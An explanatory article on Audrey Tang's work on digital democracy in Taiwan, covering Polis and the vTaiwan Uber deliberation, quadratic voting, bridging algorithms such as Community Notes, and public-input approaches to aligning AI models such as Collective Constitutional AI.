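# Audrey Tang on plurality, digital democracy and democratically aligned AI

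## Who is Audrey Tang, and what did digital democracy achieve in Taiwan?

Audrey Tang (唐鳳, born 1981) is a Taiwanese programmer who sat in her country's cabinet from 2016 to 2024 and is now its cyber ambassador-at-large. Abroad she is best known for digital democracy, the use of software to let many people help make policy between elections. She and the American economist E. Glen Weyl wrote "Plurality" (2024), a book about technology that helps people cooperate across their differences. Since leaving the cabinet she has argued that the public, and not only AI companies, should decide how AI systems behave. Much of her argument rests on what happened in Taiwan, and most accounts of that come from her.

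Tang grew up among activists. Her parents were journalists, and her mother co-founded a large consumer cooperative. Tang left school at 14 to start companies. By her twenties, according to the biography on her website, she was a leading figure in free software, where she built the first working version of the programming language Perl 6. Anyone may copy a free program, improve the copy (programmers call this "forking") and offer it back. A Taiwanese community called g0v, pronounced "gov zero", applied this practice to government. Its members are civic hackers, volunteers who write software for public purposes. They take an official website whose address ends in gov.tw, build a better one, and publish it at the same address with a zero in place of the "o".

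In March 2014 students occupied Taiwan's parliament for just over three weeks to stop a trade agreement with China, a protest that became known as the Sunflower Movement. Tang and other g0v volunteers livestreamed from the building so that people outside could follow the debates. The government wanted help because it was weak. The president's approval stood at 9 percent, Tang recalled in an interview with the doctoral researcher Richard Haddock on archive.tw, a site that holds transcripts of her conversations. Jaclyn Tsai, a minister in that government, took Tang on as a "reverse mentor", a young outsider who advises a minister. Tsai also went to a g0v hackathon to propose a platform where citizens could discuss new laws, as Moats and Tseng recount in *Sorting a Public?*, and volunteers turned the idea into vTaiwan.

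The next government brought Tang into the cabinet in 2016 as a minister without portfolio, meaning she did not head a ministry. She said in archive.tw's *Meeting with Reporters sans frontières* (2017) that she had a team of about 20. In 2022 she became the first Minister of Digital Affairs, with about 600 staff, and she held the post until 2024.

Tang calls herself a "conservative anarchist". "Anarchist" means that she neither gives nor takes orders and relies on people volunteering, and "conservative" means that she would rather build alongside existing institutions and traditions than tear them down. She was also known in office for "radical transparency", publishing transcripts of the meetings she chaired and the interviews she gave. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Conversation with Ezra Klein* is a typical example, a line-by-line transcript of a background conversation with a journalist.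 These transcripts let anyone check her statements against each other.

### How Polis works

The best-known part of vTaiwan is Polis, opinion-mapping software dating from 2012. Its developers describe the method in *Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren et al., 2021). A convener poses a question and usually supplies a few opening statements. Participants see one statement at a time and vote agree, disagree or pass. They can add short statements but cannot reply to other people's, so arguments can't develop in threads. Moderators can reject statements they find abusive, unclear or repetitive.

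The software records the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement, using +1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass. Hardly anyone votes on everything, so the software fills each gap with the average vote on that statement, and it drops people who cast fewer than seven votes. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, then finds the two directions along which the votes vary most and gives each person a position on both, so that people who vote alike are close together on a map. K-means clustering then divides people into groups by repeatedly assigning each person to the nearest of several centres and adjusting the centres until they stop moving. The software tries two to five groups and keeps the number that separates people best. Because none of these steps requires the software to process language, it worked in Chinese from the first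 day.

The last step is what Tang means by bridging, ranking statements by the approval they win from people who usually disagree. For each group, the software estimates the chance that a member agrees with a statement. Then it multiplies the estimates:

score = product over all groups of (agree votes + 1) / (votes + 2)

The added 1 and 2 set the estimate at one half when nobody in a group has voted. Small and colleagues call the result "group-aware consensus", though "group-informed consensus" is the more common name.

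Suppose 100 people, 80 in one group and 20 in another, all vote on two statements. In the large group 76 people agree with statement A, and in the small group 2 do. That is 78 percent overall, but A's Polis score is 77/82 × 3/22, or about 0.13. Statement B has the agreement of 56 people in the large group and 14 in the small one, which is only 70 percent overall, but it scores 57/82 × 15/22, or about 0.47. An ordinary poll would rank A first, but Polis ranks B first by a wide margin because it gives the two groups equal weight.

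The ranking therefore depends on how the software divides people into groups. If all 100 people are put into a single group, A scores 0.77 and B scores 0.70, which reverses the order. Polis can never do this because it always looks for at least two groups. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) gives some reason to doubt how reliable those groups are. Gelauff collected the complete vote records of 119 Polis conversations and could not reproduce the reported groups from the exported data, because the live software starts each calculation from the previous result and the export keeps only the final one. A fresh calculation on the final votes gave a different number of groups in 42 of 112 conversations. Gelauff does not claim that the new numbers are better, but advises conveners to run their own analysis once voting closes.

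Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, objects to earlier steps. Filling the gaps with averages attributes opinions to people who never expressed them. Principal component analysis was not designed for votes of this kind. A person can also end up in a group whose centre is far from their views, which is a problem for a method that is supposed to respect minorities.

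### The Uber deliberation of 2015

Uber arrived in Taipei in July 2013, registered as an information-services company, and soon began sending out private cars with non-professional drivers. Taxi associations protested a year later, and fines began in September 2014. This chronology comes from a July 2018 investigation report (*調查報告*) by the Control Yuan (監察院), the branch of Taiwan's government that investigates the others. In January 2015 the transport ministry restated three non-negotiable positions to Uber: private cars would get no exemption, the ministry had authority over Uber's transport business, and Uber had to pay tax on its Taiwanese income.

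Jaclyn Tsai handed the dispute to vTaiwan. Tang said the platform would discuss the taxation, insurance and registration of drivers for UberX, the service that used private cars, "Nothing more nothing less." Noema's *The Frontiers Of Digital Democracy* describes vTaiwan's process in four stages: facts, feelings, ideas and decisions. vTaiwan used Polis for the feelings stage. On the page that opened the vote, *UberX 自用車載客*, vTaiwan asked whether UberX should obey the same laws as taxis and rental firms, and told people to begin each statement with "I feel". It also explained that the purpose was to find the range of opinion and what the camps had in common, not to count heads.

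Voting ran from mid-July to mid-August 2015. The organisers invited taxi and Uber drivers and bought Facebook advertisements to reach a wider public. Moats and Tseng count 1,737 participants, 47,539 votes and 196 statements. After moderation and the seven-vote rule, Small and colleagues had 1,238 people and 98 statements left to analyse. They found two groups, one for Uber and one against. That division accounted for 22 percent of the variation in the votes, and a second dimension, roughly attitudes to regulation, accounted for another 6 percent, so the famous map leaves out more than two thirds of the variation.

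Both camps wanted liability insurance, fair rules and safety, and liked the idea that the government should use Uber's arrival to improve taxis. An analysis on vTaiwan's own site, *uberX 載客意見徵集分析報告*, names three shared points: support for the sharing economy, laws that keep up with technology, and safety first. Tang's list is taxation, regulation and insurance. The lists overlap only slightly, and some items are too general to settle much. A taxi driver and an Uber driver can both put safety first and still disagree about whether a private car may carry paying passengers. Agreement is also the normal result on Polis. Across Gelauff's conversations, 82 percent of statements with at least ten votes drew more agreement than disagreement.

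Tang recalls on archive.tw that vTaiwan used about ten statements with at least 85 percent support as the agenda for a livestreamed meeting, and the organisers asked Uber and the taxi association to commit to each one. According to *from vTaiwan How has the discussion on Uber evolved in vTaiwan?*, a translated account from the period, the government had promised beforehand to adopt the agreed points or explain, one by one, why it could not.

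Tang has often given a brief account of what happened next. "We took those bridging items and made them law," she said in an interview with Sun, *doing DOGE right (ft. audrey tang)*, adding that this was how Taiwan resolved the matter. The Control Yuan's chronology is more complicated. In November 2015 Uber's regional manager promised the government insurance, tax payments and a legal way of operating but, the investigators write, took no concrete steps. In July 2016 two thousand taxis converged on parliament and the presidential office. That October the transport ministry finished its rules for "diversified taxis", which must not be yellow, must take bookings through an app, and must offer fare estimates, driver ratings and electronic payment. In January 2017 parliament raised the maximum fine to NT$25 million, and within five weeks the authorities had fined Uber NT$1.03 billion. On 3 February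 Uber (2017) was still calling it absurd to register as a taxi company. A week later it suspended its private-car service. It returned in April through rental-car firms, which set off new complaints from taxi drivers. By April 2018 there were 1,112 diversified taxis on the road, 1.3 percent of all taxis.

In an August 2026 talk on archive.tw, Tang corrected the claim by people abroad that "Taiwan solved the Uber problem in three weeks", saying "It was not like that." Finding the agreement took three weeks, she said, but turning it into institutions and law took about three years of negotiation with officials and legislators. She added that few drivers had known about vTaiwan or used it, partly because the site worked badly on phones, and that some of the people who most needed to be heard may never have appeared on the chart. This was a change from her earlier argument that there was "less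 of a representation problem" because practically all drivers carried a mobile phone.

vTaiwan seems to deserve only part of the credit for the outcome. Moats and Tseng, relying on Tseng's earlier research, report that its results fed into the legislative process and that the ministry revised several clauses. The diversified-taxi rules also appear to answer the call for better taxis. But the Control Yuan's investigators never mention vTaiwan in their account, and they credit the fines with ending the private-car service. Two of the points on Tang's list, tax and regulation, were also government demands six months before anyone voted. It seems most likely that the deliberation helped officials see which reforms both camps could accept, and that enforcement ended the private-car service.

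Tang says that independent scholars have examined the Uber data and found it reliable. The closest study, by Moats and Tseng, is more mixed. They used daily voting data to trace how the groups formed. Polis showed four groups on the first day, three on the second, and two from the third day until the end. Many people in the "anti-Uber" group voted for statements that praised Uber's price and flexible work, while many in the "pro-Uber" group wanted insurance and compliance with local rules. This supports Tang's claim of hidden common ground. It also suggests that the two camps were partly a product of the software and of an opening question that invited a yes or a no. Moderators deleted and reworded statements throughout. The discussion turned towards plain praise and blame of Uber slightly after the display had settled on two groups. Moats and Tseng suspect that the display hardened the division,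 but say they cannot prove it. Their own maps leave out negative votes, which may make the public look less divided than it was.

### Petitions, Participation Officers and masks

vTaiwan handled a small number of mostly digital questions. For everything else the government built Join, a national platform on which a petition with 5,000 signatures earns a formal reply from the responsible ministry. Under each petition, arguments for and against stand in two columns that people can vote up or down, again with no reply button. Draft regulations also went online for comment, and Tang says that she lengthened the comment period to 60 days, from 7 or 14.

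Tang set up a network of Participation Officers, civil servants in each ministry who deal with the public, to make ministries answer in good faith. She told Haddock that the officers took on two cases each month, one they chose by vote from the petitions and one that ministers had put forward. This went on for three years before the pandemic. In the case she likes to tell, people complained in 2017 that the tax-filing software was "explosively hostile" to Mac users, and the finance ministry invited them to help design the next year's version. Though modest, this case may show the method's value better than Uber does, because the people with the grievance took part directly and the ministry could act alone. Tang also kept open office hours at the Social Innovation Lab, a public space in Taipei. The National Action Plan for Open Government, which all ministers have endorsed, now commits ministries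 to this kind of work and is subject to independent international review.

The mask map of 2020 made Tang famous abroad. When masks ran short at the start of the pandemic, the government rationed them through pharmacies and published each pharmacy's stock as open data, which volunteers used to build maps of where masks remained. Tang says this took about three days because g0v had already built the same tools to map air and water quality. The data also helped officials and volunteers debate fairness, for instance whether to equalise people's distance from a pharmacy or their travel time. Equalising travel time was better for rural areas. But the epidemic command centre set the goals, and civic hackers worked on how to carry them out fairly. The map is therefore an example of what open data can do for a government that people already trust, rather than of citizens making policy.

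### Criticisms of the record

The most common complaint is that few people take part and that they are untypical. 曾 (2025), in *開放政府的理性規劃與治理弔詭*, a Taiwanese study of the paradoxes of open government, lists unrepresentative participation among them, along with information overload, slower decisions and a risk of more state surveillance. vTaiwan's "no headcount" rule partly addressed this, since a small group matters as much as a big one if the aim is to find the range of views. But the rule only helps groups that take part. The bridging score can give 20 taxi drivers a near-veto, but only if they have heard of the site. Tang's later remedy was to invite people by lottery, as in a 2024 deliberation on scam advertisements.

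Critics also point out that nothing obliges the government to act. PNN, the news site of Taiwan's public broadcaster, reported that vTaiwan's founders built it to help civil servants reach decisions on disputes they would otherwise shelve, and that agencies agreed to give a first response within seven days. A promise to respond or explain has some value, but it depends on the minister who makes it. Tang replies that officials will keep using a method that saves them time without adding risk. She also acknowledges that governments use it selectively. She told Haddock that public engagement adds little when an issue is neither urgent nor unclear, and that a popular government needs it less. A sceptic could fairly say that people in power still choose when to listen.

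vTaiwan itself faded. Researchers who regularly cited 26 pieces of legislation asked Tang in January 2020 whether the number had grown, and she said on archive.tw (2020) that it had not, although a few had moved from draft to passage. So the 26 had included drafts, a detail that drops out when she speaks of more than 20 laws and regulations "passed this way". For a deliberation on AI regulation in December 2024, Yang and Bachmann (2025), in *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms*, report 104 online voters and 44 people at a workshop, all of them self-selected. Liu and Chiang (2024), in *Civic Technology and Its Role in Digital Democracy*, a study for the digital ministry, trace g0v's difficulties to its dependence on volunteers and its loose structure. Tang offers a related explanation: the projects of a minister without portfolio often fade when the next minister arrives. She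 presents the Ministry of Digital Affairs as the cure, since multi-year infrastructure budgets outlast whoever wins them.

That ministry was less well received at home than Tang's reputation abroad would suggest. Opposition legislators complained that it had a large budget and little to show for it against online fraud and leaks of personal data. Her website credits her years in office with raising public trust in government from single digits to over 70 percent through innovations such as the mask map. Her own figures in the Haddock interview make that claim hard to accept. The single-digit figure, 9 percent, was the approval rating of a president from another party in 2014, two years before she joined the cabinet. Under the president who appointed her, approval fell to the 30s and then slightly lower in the first years, as the Participation Officers were starting work. It reached 70 percent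 in 2020, when Taiwan was keeping out COVID-19.

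## What does "plurality" mean, and how are its tools meant to work?

Taiwan had no digital minister before Tang joined the cabinet in 2016, so officials asked her to write her own job description. She recalls writing it in Wellington, New Zealand, as a short poem that gives technology industry phrases a more social meaning. The "internet of things" becomes an "internet of beings", virtual reality becomes shared reality, and machine learning becomes collaborative learning. The last lines answer the American inventor Ray Kurzweil's slogan, "the singularity is near", with "The Plurality is here". Kurzweil's singularity is the moment when machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence and change becomes explosive. Tang's reply is partly a pun. She often explains that *shuwei* (數位), the Mandarin word for "digital", also means "plural", so her title can also be read as minister for plurality.

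In their book's chapter *What is ⿻?*, named after the symbol of overlapping squares they use for the idea, Tang and Weyl define Plurality as "technology for collaboration across social difference". Following the philosopher Hannah Arendt, they see people as members of many overlapping groups that make them who they are, rather than as isolated individuals or parts of one big whole. They also adopt the philosopher Danielle Allen's view that these differences drive progress when people form ties across them. Tang's own contribution is the engineering idea that digital technology should harness difference, as an engine gets useful work from fuel that could otherwise explode.

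A later chapter, *Collaborative Technology and Democracy*, describes the trade-off the tools are meant to improve. A small group can discuss an issue in depth, while an election can include a hundred million people but each conveys very little by marking a ballot. Tang and Weyl want methods that let large and varied groups say more to each other, or let rich conversations include more people.

### The two rival outlooks

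Tang and Weyl define their position against two others, whose names they borrow from the computer game Civilization VI. *A Widening Gulf* calls the first "synthetic technocracy". Its adherents expect AI to make material goods abundant. The state would share out the proceeds, usually as a basic income, and experts would keep tight control of the most dangerous systems. The second, "corporate libertarianism", is the hope that markets and cryptography will replace much of the state, through currencies that no government issues and even private territories. They associate technocracy with Sam Altman of OpenAI and libertarianism with the investor Peter Thiel.

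Their case against technocracy and libertarianism starts from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who locate free societies in a "narrow corridor" between social collapse and authoritarian rule. In this argument, technocracy pushes societies towards authoritarian rule because it lets a few engineers from similar backgrounds set rules for billions of people and creates choke points that an autocrat could seize. Libertarianism pushes them towards collapse by weakening shared norms and moving money beyond the reach of law. Both outlooks leave out the associations between individuals and society as a whole, on which democracy depends. They also blame democratic governments for cutting spending on research and leaving the digital public square to private companies.

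Tang and Weyl say they will accept each side's grievances even where the evidence is imperfect, and they concede that scholars disagree about how far social media caused polarisation.

 This makes the diagnosis more convincing as a warning about two temptations than as a history of what went wrong.

Weyl came to these ideas from work on markets, having co-written *Radical Markets*. In *Why I Am a Pluralist* (2022), he credits Allen and Tang, among others, with much of what he had learned since that book. Vitalik Buterin, who founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, introduced him to Tang in 2018, as Weyl recalls in the interview *Is Technology at War With Democracy?*. Buterin is a friend of the project, and his *Plurality philosophy in an incredibly oversized nutshell* (2024) is a sympathetic reading of the book *Plurality*. He presents it as a possible answer to a problem for people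 who value freedom: public goods matter more than they used to, and makers of modern technology keep power over it after they have sold it.

Tang and Weyl also tried to write the book using the methods it describes. They kept the text on GitHub, a site where programmers track changes to shared code, and dozens of people contributed. The authors gave up their copyright, so anyone may copy, alter or sell the book. Volunteers have translated it into more than a dozen languages, according to the book's website.

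### Quadratic voting

Majority rule counts how many people want something but doesn't measure how much they want it. In *Voting Squared*, Posner and Weyl (2015) imagine a town where 10,000 people value a new park at $100 each and 11,000 would each pay $2 to avoid it. The majority blocks the park, although building it would leave the town $978,000 better off overall.

Quadratic voting lets people cast several votes on one question at a rising price: n votes cost n² credits. The first vote costs 1, the second another 3, the third another 5. Suppose that the outcome is worth v to a voter and that each extra vote has a chance p of deciding it. An extra vote is then worth v × p. Its price is roughly 2n, so the voter stops buying at about

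n = (v × p) / 2

If p is the same for everybody, people buy votes in proportion to how much they care. Each supporter of the park buys 50 times as many votes as each opponent, and the park wins. At a flat price per vote, people wouldn't buy in proportion to how much they care, because anyone who found one vote worth buying would spend everything on votes.

Posner and Weyl's voters pay with money, which raises the worry that the rich could buy more influence. *Meeting with Glen Weyl* (2018), a transcript from PDIS, Tang's government innovation office, records a proposal to give every citizen the same budget of "voice credits" instead. Tang and Peng (2019) reported that Taiwan had adopted this method in the Presidential Hackathon, a yearly contest in which teams of officials, academics and activists propose solutions to public problems. They also noted that Colorado's legislature had used it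 to rank budget priorities.

Everyone with a verified account on the Join petition platform gets 99 credits. A voter who loves one project can give it 9 votes for 81 credits, but 10 votes would take 100. The voter can use 16 of the remaining 18 credits to give a second project 4 votes, and the last 2 to give two more projects one vote each. The total is then 15 votes across four projects. Someone who likes 11 projects equally can give each of them 3 votes, for a total of 33. The 99-credit limit thus encourages people to look beyond their favourite.

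Tang says that people spread their credits over five or more projects on average, so most of them see at least one of their choices reach the top 20. Tang also says that they feel no need to vote strategically. That claim assumes that p is the same for every project. But in a race for 20 places, a vote for a project that is certain to win or lose is wasted, so a strategic voter would move credits to projects near the cut-off.

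The Presidential Hackathon put the method to real use, but the stakes were low and the public's power was also limited. Its 2020 rules gave citizens' scores a weight of 30 percent and judges' scores 70 percent in the first selection, and left the later rounds to judges alone (Presidential Hackathon, 2020). Citizens' votes could still matter because, as the innovation office noted in *When We Wish Together We Accomplish Together*, a point or two often decided who advanced. Taiwan's Presidential Office counted almost 12,000 voters in the contest's fourth year.

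Higher stakes would make cheating more attractive. Two voters who each want a different project to win can each give their favourite 9 votes if they act alone. If they agree to each give 7 votes to both projects, each voter spends 98 credits and each project gets 14 votes. One person with ten fake accounts could give a single project 90 votes. In *⿻ Voting*, Tang and Weyl admit that the rule is optimal only when voters act independently. They suggest discounting the votes of people who have close social ties, which would require identifying those people.

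### Digital identity and data coalitions

Taiwan's attempt at a digital identity shows how hard that requirement is to meet. The interior ministry planned to replace paper identity cards with a chip card, the New eID. Rights groups and security experts objected that using the card would leave a trail of personal data and that no dedicated law governed it. The cabinet suspended the plan in January 2021, pending such a law.

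The Ministry of Digital Affairs later took a different approach with a digital wallet, a phone app that holds credentials signed by the agencies that issue them. The holder can reveal only the fact needed, so a shop checking a customer's age can learn that the customer is over 18 without seeing a name or date of birth. A similar proof could keep fake accounts out of a quadratic vote, but it would not stop the two real people who trade votes. Discounting their votes, which is Tang and Weyl's remedy for collusion, would mean collecting the sort of information about relationships that the wallet is designed to keep private, so it conflicts with their remedy for fake identities.

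Data coalitions apply collective bargaining to information. One household's air-quality readings are worth little, but thousands of households that pool their readings can negotiate with an agency or company over who uses the data and for what. *The Life of a Digital Democracy* describes hackathon teams that used data coalitions to monitor air quality and give early warning of wildfires.

### Bridging on social media

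Polis applies bridging to short statements in a consultation. The largest use of the idea is Community Notes, a feature of the social network X that lets volunteers attach corrections and context to posts. Other volunteers rate each note, and X's algorithm looks for notes that appeal to raters who usually disagree. It fits this equation to all the ratings at once:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

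The algorithm infers viewpoints from which people rate the same notes alike, and in practice these viewpoints tend to follow the left–right divide. The fitting procedure penalises large values of helpfulness more heavily than large values of viewpoint, so a note gets little credit for helpfulness when a shared viewpoint can explain its support. In the basic version of the rule, X shows a note to everyone when its helpfulness reaches about 0.40. X has also added further models and checks.

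Suppose the overall mean is 0.3, all raters are equally lenient, and their viewpoints are either +1 or −1. Raters on the plus side give note A 0.9, and those on the minus side give it 0.1. Ignoring the penalties, the equation gives A a helpfulness of 0.2 and a viewpoint of 0.4, so A stays hidden. Both sides give note B 0.72, so its helpfulness is 0.42, its viewpoint is zero, and it is shown. If four fifths of the raters are on the plus side, A still stays hidden, even though its average rating of 0.74 is higher than B's.

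Notes that pass seem to reduce how far posts spread. *Community Notes Reduce Engagement with and Diffusion of False Information Online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) compared posts that received notes with statistical estimates of how the same posts would have spread without them. Reposts fell by almost half after a note appeared, but by only about 12 percent over a post's whole life, because most of the spreading had happened before then. Most notes are also never published. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas found in 2025 that more than 90 percent of submitted notes never reached the public. Requiring agreement across camps makes a note more credible, but it also takes time and leaves many disputed posts without one.

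Tang wants to apply bridging to the whole feed. *Prosocial Media* (Weyl, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025), a paper she co-wrote, argues that platforms use people's social ties to choose posts and then damage those ties by maximising engagement, meaning clicks, replies and time spent. The alternative platform it proposes would identify communities from declared membership or shared attitudes. It would promote posts that win agreement across a community's internal divisions ("bridging") or represent its different sides fairly ("balancing"). Each post would carry a label showing which community it bridges or balances. A churchgoer might see that a post about immigration has support from both the liberal and the conservative wings of the church. Communities and individuals could pay subscriptions to give more weight to the content they value, with subsidies for those that cannot yet afford it.

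The labels may be the most useful part, since they could show people what others in their community accept even if the ranking changed little. The payments are harder to defend. They would make platforms less dependent on advertising, but would also let richer communities buy influence over what people see unless the subsidies were generous.

Whether such a feed could keep its users is an empirical question. *Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023) points out that optimising more for bridging means optimising less for engagement, but leaves open how sharply the two conflict. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), researchers used a browser extension to re-rank the feeds of more than 9,000 people for six months around the 2024 American election. This reduced hostility between party supporters very slightly, by about 0.03 standard deviations, without a general collapse in use. Instead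 of bridging, software can also rank comments by their content. In *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity* (2024), it scored them for qualities such as curiosity, and readers found the re-ranked discussions more respectful and trustworthy.

### Broad listening in Japan

Broad listening starts from what people write in their own words, whereas Polis and Community Notes work from votes and ratings. A language model typically breaks thousands of comments into separate points, groups similar points, and summarizes each group for a politician or official. Tang contrasts this with broadcasting, in which one person speaks to many. In her 2025 interview with Haddock, she said that Polis-style tools used to hit limits at scale because it was hard to combine the meaning of so many contributions, and that language models had changed this.

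Her favourite example is Takahiro Anno, a Japanese AI engineer and science-fiction writer. By Tang's account, Anno read "Plurality" and decided to run for office without a party. Anno's 2024 campaign for governor of Tokyo used AI to sort public comments and revised its manifesto in response. Anno came fifth, with about 154,000 votes. A new party, Team Mirai ("future"), followed. It won just over 2 percent of the national vote in 2025, and Anno entered the upper house.

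In February 2026 the party won 11 seats in the lower house, HuffPost Korea reported in an interview with Anno. This was a good result for a party less than a year old, but 11 of 465 seats give it little power. The governing Liberal Democrats won what Ziegler (2026), in *Japans Opposition ist so tief gespalten wie noch nie*, calls a historic victory. That October three larger parties agreed on a plan to abolish 31 of the seats filled by proportional representation. Anno opposed it, saying it would make it harder for newcomers and new parties to emerge, according to J-CAST ニュース's *「新人や新しい政党が出てきにくくなる」安野貴博氏、比例31削減に反対* (2026).

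Team Mirai is the best evidence so far that a party can campaign on these ideas and win seats. It is weaker evidence for the method, because voters may have liked the policies or the candidate. Broad listening also requires readers of an AI summary to trust that the model grouped the comments sensibly and did not drop the awkward ones, whereas Polis participants vote on somebody's exact words. Links from each summary to the original comments help if people follow them.

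### Criticisms of plurality

The book's evidence is weak relative to its ambitions. It cites Taiwan's decade of 3 percent average growth and unemployment just under 4 percent, but says that tracing the causal effects of so many projects is beyond its scope. Taiwan also makes most of the world's advanced semiconductors, which gives it another reason to prosper. Ovadya and Thorburn are similarly careful about bridging. They diagram how it might benefit society, but add that researchers still have to establish which of the causal links hold.

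Tang and Weyl raise another objection themselves. They worry that people who cooperate across their differences may become more alike, as cultures have through global trade, and so use up the diversity that Tang and Weyl value. They answer that meetings between groups also create new differences, as when psychology and economics produced behavioural economics. On voting, they argue that discounting support from people who always side together would stop the same groups from forming every majority and would produce new coalitions that cut across the old ones. Both replies are plausible, though they concede that some encounters do destroy diversity.

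The political theorist Chantal Mouffe poses a harder challenge in *Agonistics*, which is on the reading list of RadicalxChange, a non-profit that promotes quadratic voting. Mouffe argues that every consensus excludes somebody, and that a healthy democracy needs opponents who fight openly over power. In a Polis conversation between landlords and tenants, for example, both groups might endorse quicker repairs and clearer contracts, and these statements would rank highest. A rent freeze would rank low, however just it was, because landlords would vote against it. If officials then acted only on what both groups supported, landlords would keep the advantage they have under present arrangements.

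New coalitions do not answer this, since the landlords would still own the flats. Quadratic voting helps somewhat, because it lets tenants who care intensely about rent outvote landlords who care less, but landlords may care just as much. Ovadya and Thorburn's work offers a more modest defence of bridging. They describe cases where people revise their beliefs about what others think without changing their own opinions. Tenants might still demand a rent freeze after learning that many landlords also want clearer contracts. Bridging is easier to defend as a way for opponents to understand each other than as a rule for deciding which demands the government should meet.

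## Can citizens decide how AI should behave?

Alignment means making AI systems act in accordance with human values and intentions. To align a model, companies train it to favour some answers over others, and somebody has to choose which. Tang (2025), in *AI Alignment Cannot Be Top-Down*, objects that too few people make this choice and calls the approach "highly vertical". A small circle in a few private companies picks the training data, sets the objectives and defines what counts as aligned. When a model misbehaves, the same people patch it according to their own judgement of the risk.

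Her main reason is that alignment depends on context. A model that puts free expression first is easier to use for scams and disinformation, and societies differ on how much of that risk they will accept for the sake of free expression. Tang sees no principled reason to think a small group could settle such trade-offs for everyone. She expects the stakes to rise as institutions use models to draft laws, grade exams and screen welfare claims, because the models' assumptions will then affect whose experience counts as evidence.

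Tang cites social media as a warning. In the 2010s, platforms wrote global rules centrally and enforced them with filters and human reviewers, and Facebook failed to stop military-run disinformation that fuelled attacks on the Rohingya in Myanmar. Tang contrasts this with X's Community Notes, which volunteers write. The comparison only partly supports her argument. Facebook might have done much better in Myanmar under central control if it had employed more staff who knew the country, and Community Notes publishes only a minority of the notes its volunteers write.

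Differences between societies also don't settle who should decide. A company could tailor its model to every country and still make all the choices itself. Tang needs a separate argument that people are entitled to a say. Civic AI, her project with the Oxford researcher Caroline Green, argues in its FAQ that people should have a say because the decisions affect their lives, even if somebody else could decide more competently.

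Tang wants frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models, to move first by publishing specifications. These are plain-language documents that state how a model should behave, with a record of every revision. Some prototypes also cite the clause behind an answer. If a chatbot refused to recommend a candidate, it would cite its rule on political neutrality, and a journalist could check whether it treated every party the same. But a model can cite a clause that didn't influence its answer, so outsiders would still have to test what it does.

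She also wants laws that let users take their data with them when they change services, as Utah's Digital Choice Act does for social networks. If leaving is easy, companies have more reason to treat people well.

Her last proposal is community-scale assistants, which are models tuned to the dialect, history and norms of one community. Developers commonly train a model on people's ratings of its answers. Under "Reinforcement Learning from Community Feedback", an answer would earn a high reward only if people with opposing views found it reasonable. Suppose drivers and cyclists rate two answers about a new bicycle lane. One pleases the cyclists but angers the drivers. The other describes both the lost parking and the expected safety gains, and both groups find it reasonable. Training would favour the second answer even in a town where most people cycle. An evasive answer might also offend nobody,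 so the method would work only if raters gave evasive answers low ratings.

### Trials with AI companies

In 2023 Tang and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit research group, introduced alignment assemblies, public deliberations about how AI should behave or be governed. In a meeting transcribed by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba asked Tang how much the broader public could settle questions of AI policy, and where such methods fail. She recommended using several methods at once, including assemblies of randomly selected people.

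An early exercise with OpenAI surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans. Before the report was finished, Tang told an interviewer that the exercise's main idea was that nobody wanted OpenAI "randomly adjusting a monoculture for everyone", according to another transcript from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs.

OpenAI then gave ten teams $100,000 each to test methods of public input through its Democratic Inputs to AI programme. It said from the start that the results would not bind the company. In one project, Recursive Public, vTaiwan and the British think tank Chatham House looked for agreement about AI governance among specialists, policymakers and the general public, including through face-to-face workshops in Taipei and Tainan. In a later conversation recorded by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, Vehbi Deger Turan told Tang that people responded much more strongly to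 a project that let them hear the speakers' voices than to Recursive Public, which gave them only text. Tang replied that the team had filmed its workshops but had no way to import the video.

Anthropic has trained a model using principles that members of the public helped write. Its method, constitutional AI, gives a model a list of written principles and trains it to judge its own answers against them. In Collective Constitutional AI, which Anthropic ran with the Collective Intelligence Project in 2023, about 1,000 American adults contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis. The researchers kept statements that won support across the opinion groups and reworded them as principles.

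About half of the ideas in the public's constitution matched those in Anthropic's. The public put more weight on balanced, objective information and on accessibility for people with disabilities. Its principles also tended to describe behaviour to encourage, while Anthropic's more often described behaviour to avoid.

The researchers then trained one model on each constitution. The two models did about equally well on tests of language understanding and mathematics, and people who used them found them about equally helpful and harmless. The publicly guided model showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories, while the two models' political leanings were similar. So public input need not make a model worse. But the researchers had considerable discretion, since they wrote the opening statements, set the threshold for agreement and turned the public's views into instructions for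 the model.

Tang has said that Claude 3 Opus, a model Anthropic released in March 2024, "was partly aligned" by this effort. Anthropic's documentation for Claude 3 supports a much smaller claim, that the company added one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution. Public input therefore reached a released product, but Anthropic chose which part to use. In the same remarks, Tang warned that anyone who can train a model to follow a list of virtues can reverse the list and get an equally capable model that is very good at polarising, isolating and bullying people.

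### Taiwan's deliberation on scam advertisements

In early 2024 scammers were flooding Taiwanese social media with advertisements that used AI to imitate famous people. Tang opened Facebook that March and saw a fake Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, offering her investment advice in Mandarin. The government did not want to censor the internet, so the digital ministry texted 200,000 random phone numbers to ask what it should do.

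Tang gave the fullest account of the numbers in written answers to a conference organiser in September 2026. In *Who Controls AI* (2026), Tang reports 1,760 valid responses, a rate of 0.88 percent. A lottery selected a mini-public of 447 people, matched to the population by age, education, region and occupation, who met in 44 online rooms of about ten. They questioned experts while AI transcribed and summarised the discussions. Tang says participants had to persuade the other nine people in their room before an idea could go further.

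Tang usually recounts three of the resulting proposals. The first would require platforms to label every advertisement as a probable scam until someone digitally signs for it. The second would make a platform liable for the full amount a viewer loses to an unsigned advertisement it runs. Under the third, if a foreign platform ignored the rules, Taiwan would slow connections to it a little more each day until its advertisers went elsewhere. At an Oxford conference in March 2026, Tang said that 85 percent of participants endorsed the core package and that the rest could live with it.

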